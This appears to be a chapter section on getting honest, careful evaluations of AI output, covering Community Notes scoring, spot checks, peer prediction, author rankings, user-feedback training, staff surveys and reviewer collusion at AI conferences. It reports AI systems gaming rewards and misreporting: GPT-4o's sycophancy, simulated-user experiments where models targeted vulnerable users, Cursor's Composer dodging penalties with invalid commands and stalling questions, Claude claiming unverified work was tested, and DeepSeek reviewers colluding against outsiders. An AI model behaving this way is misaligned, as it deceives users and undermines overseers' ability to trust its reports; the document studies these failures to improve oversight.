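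### Separating a rater's leaning from a note's quality

A developer can try to estimate evaluators' partiality and subtract it instead of excluding partial evaluators. The social network X does this for Community Notes, which volunteers write to correct posts or add context. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

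Wojcik and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name. X has since added many rules, but the basic model predicts rater u's rating of note n as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", with 0.5 in between. The number μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i(u) is how generous the rater is. The last term represents leaning. The rater tends to like the note for its point of view if the rater's f(u) and the note's f(n) have the same sign, and to dislike it if the signs differ. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it.

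The algorithm's input doesn't include which side a rater is on. The algorithm sets all these numbers together to make its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on i(u) and i(n) than on the leanings, so the algorithm attributes ratings to leanings where it can. In the basic version, a note needs an i(n) of about 0.40 for X to show it.

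For a small example, ignore the penalty and suppose that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their leanings are either +1 or −1. Ten people rate each of two notes:

| | Raters leaning +1 | Raters leaning −1 | Average rating | f(n) | i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 9 find it helpful | 0 of 1 finds it helpful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 find it helpful | 4 of 5 find it helpful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

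For Note A, the prediction has to be 1 for one side and 0 for the other. This gives 0.3 + i(n) + f(n) = 1 and 0.3 + i(n) − f(n) = 0, so f(n) is 0.5 and i(n) is 0.2. Note A has the higher average but fails, because its support comes from one side. Note B passes with an i(n) of 0.5.

A developer could apply the same model to verdicts on AI work, for instance to separate the merits of a program change from a dispute among maintainers about style. The model would need verdicts from many evaluators who had judged overlapping sets of work. If a novel has only one available reader, the developer can't tell from a single verdict which way that reader leans.

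The model also can't detect a bias that everyone shares. If all the specialists in a field overrate work on their favourite question, their ratings don't differ, so the excess goes into i(n) rather than the leaning term. Adding evaluators from outside the field might reveal the bias, but the model could then count a difference in knowledge as a difference in leaning. Suppose an AI summary correctly reports a novel's surprising ending. Readers who finished the book approve, while those who gave up halfway think the summary is wrong. If the two groups often split in this way, the model treats them as opposing camps and gives the accurate summary a low score. The Chicago residents who recognised insulting hand signs in tweets could have lost influence for the same reason.

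In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI programs write Community Notes, which people still rate. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Haiwen Li and colleagues (2025) propose training AI writers on these ratings. An AI trained this way would have to satisfy people with different leanings, so it should gain less from writing one-sided notes. But raters can agree on a note that is wrong, and the researchers warn that AI writers could learn to produce polished, persuasive notes that people find helpful even when the notes are inaccurate.

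## Getting effort and honest reports from informed evaluators

Someone who knows the material and has no strong bias may still judge the AI's work carelessly. Careful checking takes time even with prior context, and evaluators have other goals. A user wants to finish the task, so a code change that works today may seem good enough. A maintainer wants a short review queue and can get one by approving whatever passes the tests or rejecting whatever looks machine-written. An AI developer's employees want the product to succeed, which gives them a reason to excuse its faults.

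Some informed evaluators suffer the consequences of their own bad judgments. A maintainer who approves tangled code will have to work on it later, but a user who skims an AI summary and forwards it may never learn that the summary was wrong. When evaluators wouldn't otherwise face consequences for bad judgments, the developer has to create some.

### How often to check

One way to do this is the *spot check*, in which a trusted person judges a randomly chosen piece of work again and the evaluator loses something if the first verdict was wrong. Suppose careful work costs the evaluator c and raises the chance of a right verdict from q0 to q1. The developer checks each verdict with probability p, and a wrong verdict that is caught costs the evaluator L. A careless evaluator expects to lose p(1 − q0)L. A careful one expects to lose only p(1 − q1)L, but also spends c. Care is worthwhile if p(q1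 − q0)L is at least c, so the developer needs

p ≥ c / ((q1 − q0) × L).

If c is $100, q0 is 0.6, q1 is 0.9 and L is $1,000, taking care saves the evaluator an expected $300 on each checked verdict. The developer must therefore check at least one verdict in three. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive a more general condition of the same form. Their main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays and teaching assistants regrade a few.

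Raising the penalty L to $3,000 would let the developer check only one verdict in nine, but a volunteer has no fee to lose, and few freelancers would accept such a large penalty. Careful people also make mistakes. Someone who is right 90% of the time still expects to lose about $33 per verdict, so the work has to pay at least $133. That expected loss stays the same if the developer raises the penalty and reduces the checks in proportion.

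Prior context can make the condition easier to meet by lowering c, because the evaluator knows where to look, but it may also make it harder by raising q0. If a maintainer's first impression is right 80% of the time and careful work raises this to 90%, then with c and L as before the developer would have to check every verdict. Good AI work causes the same problem. When 90% of summaries are sound, an evaluator who approves them all unread is right 90% of the time. If careful reading raises that to 97%, it saves the evaluator an average of only $70 in penalties per checked verdict. That is less than the $100 cost of care, so even checking every verdict wouldn't make careful reading worthwhile. The developer would have to increase the penalty, at least for missed faults.

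The spot check also needs someone who knows the material. A teaching assistant can mark any essay in the course, but a developer who has found one reader of an obscure novel may not find another. Suppose, as in the earlier cost model, that finding an informed evaluator takes 5 hours, a fresh evaluator needs 40 hours to learn the material, and each verdict or spot check takes an hour. Five verdicts on one document take 10 hours. If the developer selects verdicts for checking independently, each with a one-in-three chance, a fresh evaluator will have to learn 87% of the documents, and checking will take an average of about 36 hours per document. Selecting one document in three at random and checking all five of its verdicts reduces the average to 15 hours. Each verdict has the same chance of being checked as before, but the checking still takes longer than getting the verdicts did.

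Skimping on the checker's preparation doesn't save much. If verdicts are yes or no, and the checker is right with probability t and makes errors independently of the evaluator, the condition becomes

p ≥ c / ((2t − 1) × (q1 − q0) × L).

If the checker is right 90% of the time, the share of verdicts that must be checked rises from 33% to 42%. If the checker is right only 60% of the time, checking every verdict would not be enough, because careful evaluators would lose money too often when the checker wrongly disagreed with them.

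### Planted items

A *planted item* is a piece of work whose quality the developer already knows, mixed in with the other work the evaluator checks. The developer can mark the evaluator's answer on it without learning the material. For example, given an accurate summary of a murder mystery, someone who hasn't read the book can make a planted item by changing the murderer's name. Developers can also find planted items in the records of software projects, which contain changes that maintainers accepted and later had to undo.

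The share of planted items replaces p in the formula. If one item in three is planted, the evaluator judges three items for every two useful verdicts, so the developer pays for 50% more work. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) dismisses both planted items and random checks as very wasteful at the necessary scale. But the paper is about crowdsourcing, where a website might need millions of cheap labels. A developer who needs a few hundred expensive verdicts may accept the extra cost.

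Dasgupta and Ghosh also report a concern from the online education company Udacity that students may work hard on the assignments that qualify them as graders and then relax. To prevent this, the developer has to plant test items throughout the work, and the evaluators must not be able to recognise them. This is unusually hard with informed evaluators, because a maintainer may remember the old change, and a reader who sees the wrong murderer named will suspect a test.

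Planting easy faults in a summary also doesn't encourage evaluators to look for hard ones. An evaluator could catch every wrong name without considering whether the summary missed the point of the book. To plant a subtle omission, the developer needs somebody who knows the book well enough to choose it. That person has to do this only once if many evaluators will judge the same summary, but for most books there may be only one or two evaluators.

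### Paying for agreement

*Peer prediction* pays evaluators according to how their reports compare with those of other evaluators, so it doesn't need trusted answers. The simplest version pays two people whenever they agree, but they can then collect the full payment by approving everything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore pay for agreement beyond chance. For each item, an evaluator receives

A − B,

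multiplied by some amount of money. A is 1 if the evaluator and a randomly chosen partner gave the same verdict on the item, and 0 otherwise. B is how often they would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates of "good" and "bad". The program estimates those rates from other items that the two did not both judge. If one person approves 60% of their other items and the partner approves 50%, B is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

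The table shows the average payment when half of the summaries are good and half have section headings, which say little about quality:

| How both evaluators decide | They agree | Expected by chance | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully, right 90% of the time | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Approve summaries with headings | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

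In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, people who make no effort learn nothing about an item, so only the first three rows are possible. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else is careful and honest, nobody gains by doing otherwise. Everyone being careful and honest is therefore an *equilibrium*, and no other equilibrium pays better.

The last row shows the objection that Gao and colleagues raise. Evaluators can notice an essay's length, formatting or grammar at a glance, and can agree perfectly by all reporting one of these instead of the essay's quality. If the feature is obvious enough, they can do this without talking to each other. In the example, judging by headings pays more than reading and takes no effort. Gao and colleagues prove that if a payment rule uses only the evaluators' reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how those reports should be distributed, there are always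 situations in which everyone would earn more by reporting a feature that takes little effort to notice.

Gao and colleagues show that spot-checking some verdicts and using peer prediction for the rest takes at least as many checks as paying a flat rate for the rest, for all the peer-prediction rules of this kind they knew of. With the numbers above, suppose that A − B is paid at $400 per point and that headings match quality 60% of the time. If everyone goes by headings, each evaluator earns $200 on an unchecked verdict. An evaluator who starts reading carefully while the others still go by headings will agree with them only 58% of the time, and earns $32. Spot checks now have to make up for the lost $168 as well as the $100 of effort, which takes a checking rate of 57% instead of 33%. A checking rate of 46% would still be needed just to make everyone better off when they all read carefully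 than when they all go by headings, even if no evaluator would gain by switching alone.

This comparison counts only the checks. Gao and colleagues assume that the rewards cost nothing, as with course grades, so a developer who pays in cash would need to compare total costs. In experiments they review, some groups reported honestly under peer prediction, but one group settled on uninformative answers. Their flat-rate system worked well over three years in a large class.

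Peer prediction also needs at least two people who have judged the same item, and many books have only one available reader. Another drawback is that it pays less as the AI's work improves. If 90% of the summaries are good, careful readers earn only about 0.12 points per item, so covering $100 of effort would mean paying $868 per point instead of $313. In the maintainers' trial, the bonus for reviews that peers rated highly at least depended on what the reviewers wrote and not only on whether their verdicts matched.

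### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know their work best but also have the most reason to praise it. The *Isotonic Mechanism* addresses this by having an author who has submitted several papers rank them. The author can't use the ranking to praise every paper, because moving one up means moving another down.

Reviewers score the papers as usual. A program then adjusts the scores to fit the author's ranking, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Suppose reviewers give papers A, B and C scores of 5, 7 and 4, and the author ranks them A, B, C from best to worst. The scores of A and B contradict the ranking, so the program moves both to 6 and leaves C at 4.

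*Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) sets out two assumptions under which honest ranking is the author's best choice. The first is that each review score equals the paper's true quality plus random noise. The second is that the author's total benefit is the sum of a convex function applied to each adjusted score, so each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before it.

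The second assumption, that the author's benefit is convex in the scores, often fails. Suppose an author submits two papers that deserve 7 and 5, and reviewers score them correctly. An honest ranking leaves the scores alone, while a reversed one changes both to 6. If the author's benefit is the sum of the squared scores, honesty gives 49 + 25 = 74 and lying gives 72. But if the conference accepts every paper with at least 6 points, honesty gets one paper accepted and lying gets both in. This benefit isn't convex, because points above the threshold are worth nothing to the author. *Recommending Best Paper Awards* concedes that convexity is hard to justify for real authors and proposes using the mechanism for awards, where only very high scores matter. If an award requires 7 points, lying lowers the better paper to 6 and the author loses the award.

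The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried the mechanism from 2023 to 2025. According to *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023), 4,505 authors submitted at least two papers to the 2023 conference, and 1,331 of them provided rankings. The adjusted scores were consistently more accurate than the original ones, but the researchers had to measure accuracy against a substitute because the papers' true quality is unknown. Authors' rankings also predicted later citations and GitHub stars better than review scores did. An author has less to gain from a false ranking in an experiment than when the ranking affects acceptance, so these results are stronger evidence about what authors know than about whether they would stay honest.

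Coauthors don't always agree about their own work. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), 30.7% of pairs of coauthors gave inconsistent comparisons of their joint papers. This fell to 26.1% for papers with very different review scores. In 2026, ICML formally adopted the use of author rankings to flag papers whose review scores differ greatly from those rankings.

The same idea could work for AI output. Someone who has directed an AI agent through five program changes could rank them, while reviewers who know less about the task score them. Adjusting the scores to match the ranking would correct some of the reviewers' random errors. It wouldn't help if the reviewers had overrated all five changes, because it leaves the average score unchanged.

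### What users approve of

People who use an AI model for their own work already know the task, and they often give feedback on the result without being paid. ChatGPT users, for example, can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Clicking takes little effort and few people have a reason to lie, but the rating mostly reflects how the answer seemed at the time. A user who follows bad advice for a month is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

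In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check. The clicks probably made the problem worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the clicks.

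The update passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which tested specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who knew how the model was supposed to behave, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

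In this case, a few informed evaluators noticed something that a larger number of users had missed or enjoyed. But the evaluators were vague and more worried about tone than sycophancy, and OpenAI had no rule for weighing their concerns against good metrics. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the user tests look good.

Training on approval can also produce behaviour that harms only a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training or using other models to filter out bad answers helped in some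 cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

A developer could easily miss this, because if manipulation raised approval from 50% to 100% among the vulnerable 2%, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. Someone reading conversations at random would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing one with a vulnerable user, and would then have to recognise the manipulation. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. But two later cases, the GPT-4o episode and the coding company Cursor's training on users' behaviour, involved real people.

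### Training on the code that users keep

Cursor makes a program for writing code with AI. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit, which the user accepts by pressing a key or rejects by continuing to type. A programmer in the middle of a change knows what they were about to do, which few outside reviewers could.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains on these choices. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns

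0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Together these figures imply that the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues' 2022 study, cited in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), found that developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw from GitHub Copilot. If Tab had started from that level, users who once saw 100 suggestions and rejected 70 would now see 79 and reject about 49.

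Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that turns users' reactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

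Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Training at first discarded any example containing an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, since people who need working code will complain. This is true only of faults that users notice. In the spot-check formula, L is the trouble that bad code causes the user, and p is the chance that the user discovers the fault. p is close to 1 for a program that crashes at once, but it may be close to 0 for a security flaw, where much of the harm also falls on other people. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because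 nobody has understood what is wrong with it. In the study by Paul and colleagues, even reviewers who knew Chromium OS missed most of the access control faults.

GitHub instead designed an automated grader for Copilot's edit suggestions and trained the model on the grader's scores, so it could use code that no user had accepted or rejected. This avoids rewarding whatever pleases hurried users, but the model can then learn to exploit flaws in the grader.

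### Asking staff what a model can do

AI developers also use their employees' opinions as evidence about a new model's abilities. Employees who have worked with the model for weeks know the company's research and have seen where the model fails, but they also know that their answers could delay a product they helped build.

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, mainly asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. A "yes" would have pointed towards stricter safety requirements. Five people initially gave answers other than "unlikely". After talking to them, Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model. It concluded that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

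METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to the questions and summaries of the follow-up. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several problems. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same option as someone who thought it was zero. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the stricter level applied, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

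METR also points out that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. The follow-up may have cleared up real misunderstandings, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But it could only lower the count, because nobody asked whether the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on its own tests and the model's months of public use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was also alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of an employee survey, though he judged other companies' systems to be worse.

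For its next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its supporting software. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. The initial results of the two surveys were similar, at five out of 16 people and five out of 18 respectively. The published conclusions look different mainly because Anthropic followed up only after the first survey. Both surveys were too small to detect a modest difference between the models.

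Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI, and the average answer was about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what this figure means. On one reading, having the AI would be worth as much to Anthropic as every technical employee doing four hours of work for each hour they now put in. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, partly because research also depends on computing power. METR later said it suspected that the employees had overestimated the effect, as developers in its 2025 trial had done.

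Anthropic has since relied more on records of what happened when staff used its models. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it examined 886 everyday uses. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. One employee ran a workflow that Claude had described as "verified end-to-end", and it failed immediately. Claude did the first search for such failures, so Anthropic may have missed kinds of error that the model doesn't recognise.

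The September card for the 5.1 models reports results from CoBench, a test built from problems that Anthropic's engineers had already solved. Anthropic gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time, and asks it to find the cause of a problem. Another model compares the answer with the cause the engineers found. The engineers' knowledge supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to ask them to rate the model. Anthropic still chose the problems and the standard. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

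## Collusion between evaluators and those they judge

Spot checks and payments can make a careless evaluator careful, but they may not be enough against *collusion*, a secret agreement by which an evaluator favours the party being judged. Partiality needs no such agreement. When the work comes from an AI, the other party is usually a person or company behind it. A firm that sells a coding agent might promise a maintainer paid work for merging the agent's changes, or two researchers who submit AI-written papers might agree to praise each other's papers.

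### Why a small pool helps colluders

Informed evaluators are scarce, so a developer will tend to go back to the same few people. This makes it more likely that an evaluator will be asked to judge an ally's work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, worked out how much more likely for a conference that picks reviewers at random. If a paper gets R reviewers from a pool of N people, m of whom are the author's allies, the chance that at least one ally reviews it is

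1 − C(N − m, R) / C(N, R),

where C(N, R) is the number of ways to choose R people from N. The chance is never more than Rm/N, the average number of allies among the reviewers. In a ring of five people, each author has four allies. With four reviewers per paper, the formula gives:

| Possible reviewers | Chance that at least one is an ally |
|---|---|
| 19 | 65% |
| 99 | 15% |
| 999 | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 0.16% |

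A large conference is near the bottom of the table, while a program's maintainers or an obscure novel's readers are at the top or above it. One ally doesn't guarantee success. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a top score from an ally changed the decision for about 31% of the papers that received one.

People in a small pool also know whom to approach. Strangers who want to collude have to take a risk, because whoever first reveals which paper they wrote gives the other person evidence of the plan. Some take it anyway, and *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers look for partners who will trade high scores at a named conference.

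Finally, people in a small pool meet again. Suppose two people agree to inflate their reviews of each other's papers, where an inflated review is worth b to the author and takes effort and risk equivalent to c from the reviewer. A reviewer assigned to the partner's paper can avoid c by writing an honest review, because the partner decides separately how to review the reviewer's own paper. Xing and Brian show that if the two never deal with each other again, breaking the promise is better however large b is. Both can foresee this, so the deal should never form.

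Now suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that a cheated partner never cooperates again. Keeping the promise is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth b once. The promise holds if

δ ≥ c/b.

If b is 10 and c is 2, a 20% chance of meeting again is enough. Xing and Brian's own condition also allows for partners who don't get assigned to each other's papers. Conference deadlines recur every few months, and members of the groups where strangers find partners remember who kept their word. Maintainers of the same project may deal with each other every day. AI also lowers c, since a language model can draft a favourable review that sounds convincing.

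The damage from collusion can be hard to see in averages. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a two-person deal raised the partners' chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Colluders displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002. A conference has a limited number of places, so accepting one paper means rejecting another. A developer who collects verdicts for training has no such limit, and the reward model would learn from the inflated scores.

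Rings can also mark down other people's work. Pushing a competitor's paper below the cutoff frees a place, and if each author has the same number of papers, a ring of five is five times as likely to benefit as one author alone. Li and colleagues also ran the game with AI models as reviewers. Under one set of rules, ring members using a DeepSeek model marked down outsiders' papers in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. When the researchers told members to care only about their own papers, the rate was still 39%. The researchers had put the models in rings and given them the option to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reviewers would form rings unprompted. But replacing people with AI evaluators wouldn't by itself rule out collusion.

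### Rewarding the insider or sending in an outsider

Economists have studied the same problem inside firms. In 1986, Jean Tirole analysed an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker would pay to keep hidden. They can conceal evidence but can't invent it. The owner can prevent concealment by rewarding the supervisor for handing over the evidence with at least as much as the worker would offer as a bribe.

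In 1993, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée published a model with both an internal and an external auditor. The internal auditor is well informed but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor costs more but won't collude. The owner can rely on the internal auditor for routine checks and send in the external auditor at random.

A simplified version shows when this pays. Suppose that approval of a bad piece of work is worth G to the person who submitted it. The developer pays the insider w for each fault reported, and sends an outsider to recheck approved work with probability p. If the outsider finds a fault that the insider hid, the work is rejected after all and the two colluders lose P between them. Together they gain w by reporting the fault and an average of (1 − p)G − pP by hiding it. Collusion doesn't pay if

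p ≥ (G − w) / (G + P).

If G is $1,000, P is $3,000 and there is no reward, the developer must recheck a quarter of approvals. If G and P stay the same but the reward is $1,000, the developer doesn't need an outsider.

Whether rewards or outsiders cost less depends on how much of the work is bad. Suppose a new outside evaluator needs 40 hours to learn the material and one hour to check a piece of work, at $100 an hour. If 10% of the work is bad, rewards cost an average of $100 per piece, while having outsiders recheck a quarter of the approved 90% costs about $920 per piece. Outsiders become cheaper only when more than half of the work is bad. If each outsider can check five pieces on the same material, the cost of each recheck falls from $4,100 to $900, and the break-even point falls to about 18%. Larger penalties also make outsiders cheaper, because the developer can then use them less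 often.

An evaluator who is rewarded for finding faults can invent one in the summary of a book that nobody else has read. Tirole rules out such false claims by assuming that a supervisor can't invent evidence. The submitter could also put a fault in deliberately and share the reward for finding it. To prevent this, the developer would have to recheck some of the reported faults as well, which would again require outsiders.

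These outside checks resemble the spot checks used against carelessness, except that the expected penalty has to outweigh a bribe rather than the effort of careful work. The checker also has to come from outside the insider's circle. If everyone who knows the material belongs to that circle, the developer has to pay someone else to learn the material.

### How conferences match reviewers to papers

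Large computer science conferences have to find reviewers who know the subject for thousands of papers at once. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers.

The conference first estimates how well each reviewer suits each paper. A program compares the paper's text with the reviewer's past work and gives the pair a score between 0 and 1. Reviewers then look through titles and abstracts and *bid*, which here means saying how much they would like to review a paper. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, give the rule that AAAI used to combine the two:

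similarity = (text score)^k.

The exponent k is 0.25 for an eager bid, 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". A reviewer with a poor text score of 0.2 who bids eagerly gets a similarity of 0.67, ahead of a reviewer who scores 0.6 and doesn't bid. An optimisation program then chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity, subject to limits on each reviewer's workload and declared conflicts of interest.

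Bids are useful because reviewers know things about their own expertise that the text program misses, but they also give reviewers a lot of control over which papers they get. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) quotes figures from AAAI's 2021 conference, where 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. The organisers estimated that about four in five of these matches might not have happened without the bid.

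*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a dishonest reviewer at a conference the size of the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The reviewer bid for one target paper and against all others. A reviewer with the eighth-best text score for the paper never got it without bidding, but always got it with this strategy. Even a reviewer with the hundredth-best score got it more than a quarter of the time.

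### Rings that bid on each other's papers

*Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes a ring of reviewers that the organisers of an AI conference had uncovered. Its members told one another the titles of their papers so that they could recognise them despite anonymous review. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Once assigned the papers, they wrote very positive reviews and sometimes lobbied the senior reviewers in private. Some sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

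Littman withheld the name of the conference and most of the details, so outsiders can't judge how large the ring was or how many papers it got accepted. The problem has continued. In August 2026, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received reports and supporting evidence of possible bidding pacts.

In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether organisers could find such groups from the bids. They used two datasets, one with real bids from a 2021 conference and one with artificial bids on real papers. They picked reviewers at random, changed those reviewers' bids to imitate a ring, and ran several existing programs for finding unusually dense groups in networks.

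When ten colluders had bid on all of each other's papers, no detection program flagged groups that overlapped with the true ring by more than 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. A program that flagged ten people, five of them colluders, would score 5/15, or 33%.

Collusion is hard to detect because honest specialists also bid on each other's papers. The real data contained 13 groups of six authors in which everyone had bid on at least one paper by each of the others. The researchers assumed these people were honest, since colluders would probably have kept their bids out of the public data. Accusing such groups could ruin innocent people's reputations. People who know the same program or novel are likely to form equally close groups.

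Large, blatant rings were easier to find. When 16 reviewers had all bid on one another's papers, the best program identified them almost perfectly in both datasets. But a ring can make fewer bids, and in the real data every program failed even on rings of 34 when only half of the possible links between members existed. Colluders who avoided detection still got to review up to 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

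These programs used only bids and authorship. A program that also used reviewers' past publications might do better, because it could flag bids on papers outside a reviewer's field. But Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah found in *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that colluders can mislead text matching too. An author and a reviewer can each adjust what they give the matching program so that the reviewer appears to suit the paper. In simulations with data from NeurIPS 2023, another large AI conference, these adjustments moved 67% of reviewers who had ranked 1,001st for a paper into the top five.

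Requiring reviewers to list at least ten past papers cut the success rate to 19% in a separate test. Averaging the similarity over all of a reviewer's papers, instead of using the closest one, also helped. A developer who finds informed evaluators through their public profiles would face the same problem, since people can edit their profiles to suit the job.

### Assigning reviewers partly at random

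A conference can limit collusion without knowing who is colluding. Jecmen and colleagues' 2020 method replaces the fixed assignment with probabilities. Let S(r, p) be the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, and F(r, p) the chance that r gets p. The program chooses the values of F to maximise

the sum over all pairs of S(r, p) × F(r, p),

subject to

0 ≤ F(r, p) ≤ Q.

Each paper's chances of going to the different reviewers must add up to the number of reviews it needs, and each reviewer's chances can't add up to more than their workload. A second program then draws an assignment at random to match these chances. However a reviewer manipulates bids or text, their chance of getting a particular paper never exceeds the cap Q.

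Suppose two papers each need one reviewer, and Kim wants Paper A because a friend wrote it:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lee | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Without a cap, Kim always gets Paper A and the total similarity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the other assignment. If Q is 0.8, the program picks the better assignment 80% of the time and the average total is 1.62, or 95% of the maximum. If Q is 0.5, Kim gets Paper A half the time and the average falls to 1.5, or 88% of the maximum.

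The measured losses are similar. With Q at 0.5, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the maximum similarity on the 2018 ICLR data. Similarity isn't the same as review quality, though. Dishonest bids also raise it, so part of any loss at a real conference may come from breaking up matches the conference is better off without.

Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, improved the method. If three reviewers suit three papers equally well and Q is 0.5, the original program may choose between only two of the reviewers for each paper. Their program gives less credit for each further increase in a pair's probability, so it spreads the chances over all three. A colluder's chance of getting a particular paper then falls from a half to a third, with no loss of similarity.

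AAAI used randomised assignment for part of its 2022 conference, and NeurIPS adopted Xu and colleagues' version in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that the NeurIPS assignment kept 98% of the maximum match quality, but the most likely reviewer-paper pairs still had a 90% chance of being assigned. The organisers had chosen a moderate amount of randomness for the first attempt.

For 2026, AAAI added penalties for suspicious patterns to the program that assigns reviewers. The program avoids giving a paper to two people who have written papers together, and avoids assigning two reviewers to each other's papers if they have bid on them. According to Cui and colleagues, the first round of assignments kept 97.2% of the maximum match quality. The usual method would have produced 950 of these reciprocal pairs, and the new one produced none. Many of the 950 were probably innocent, since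 specialists often want to read each other's work.

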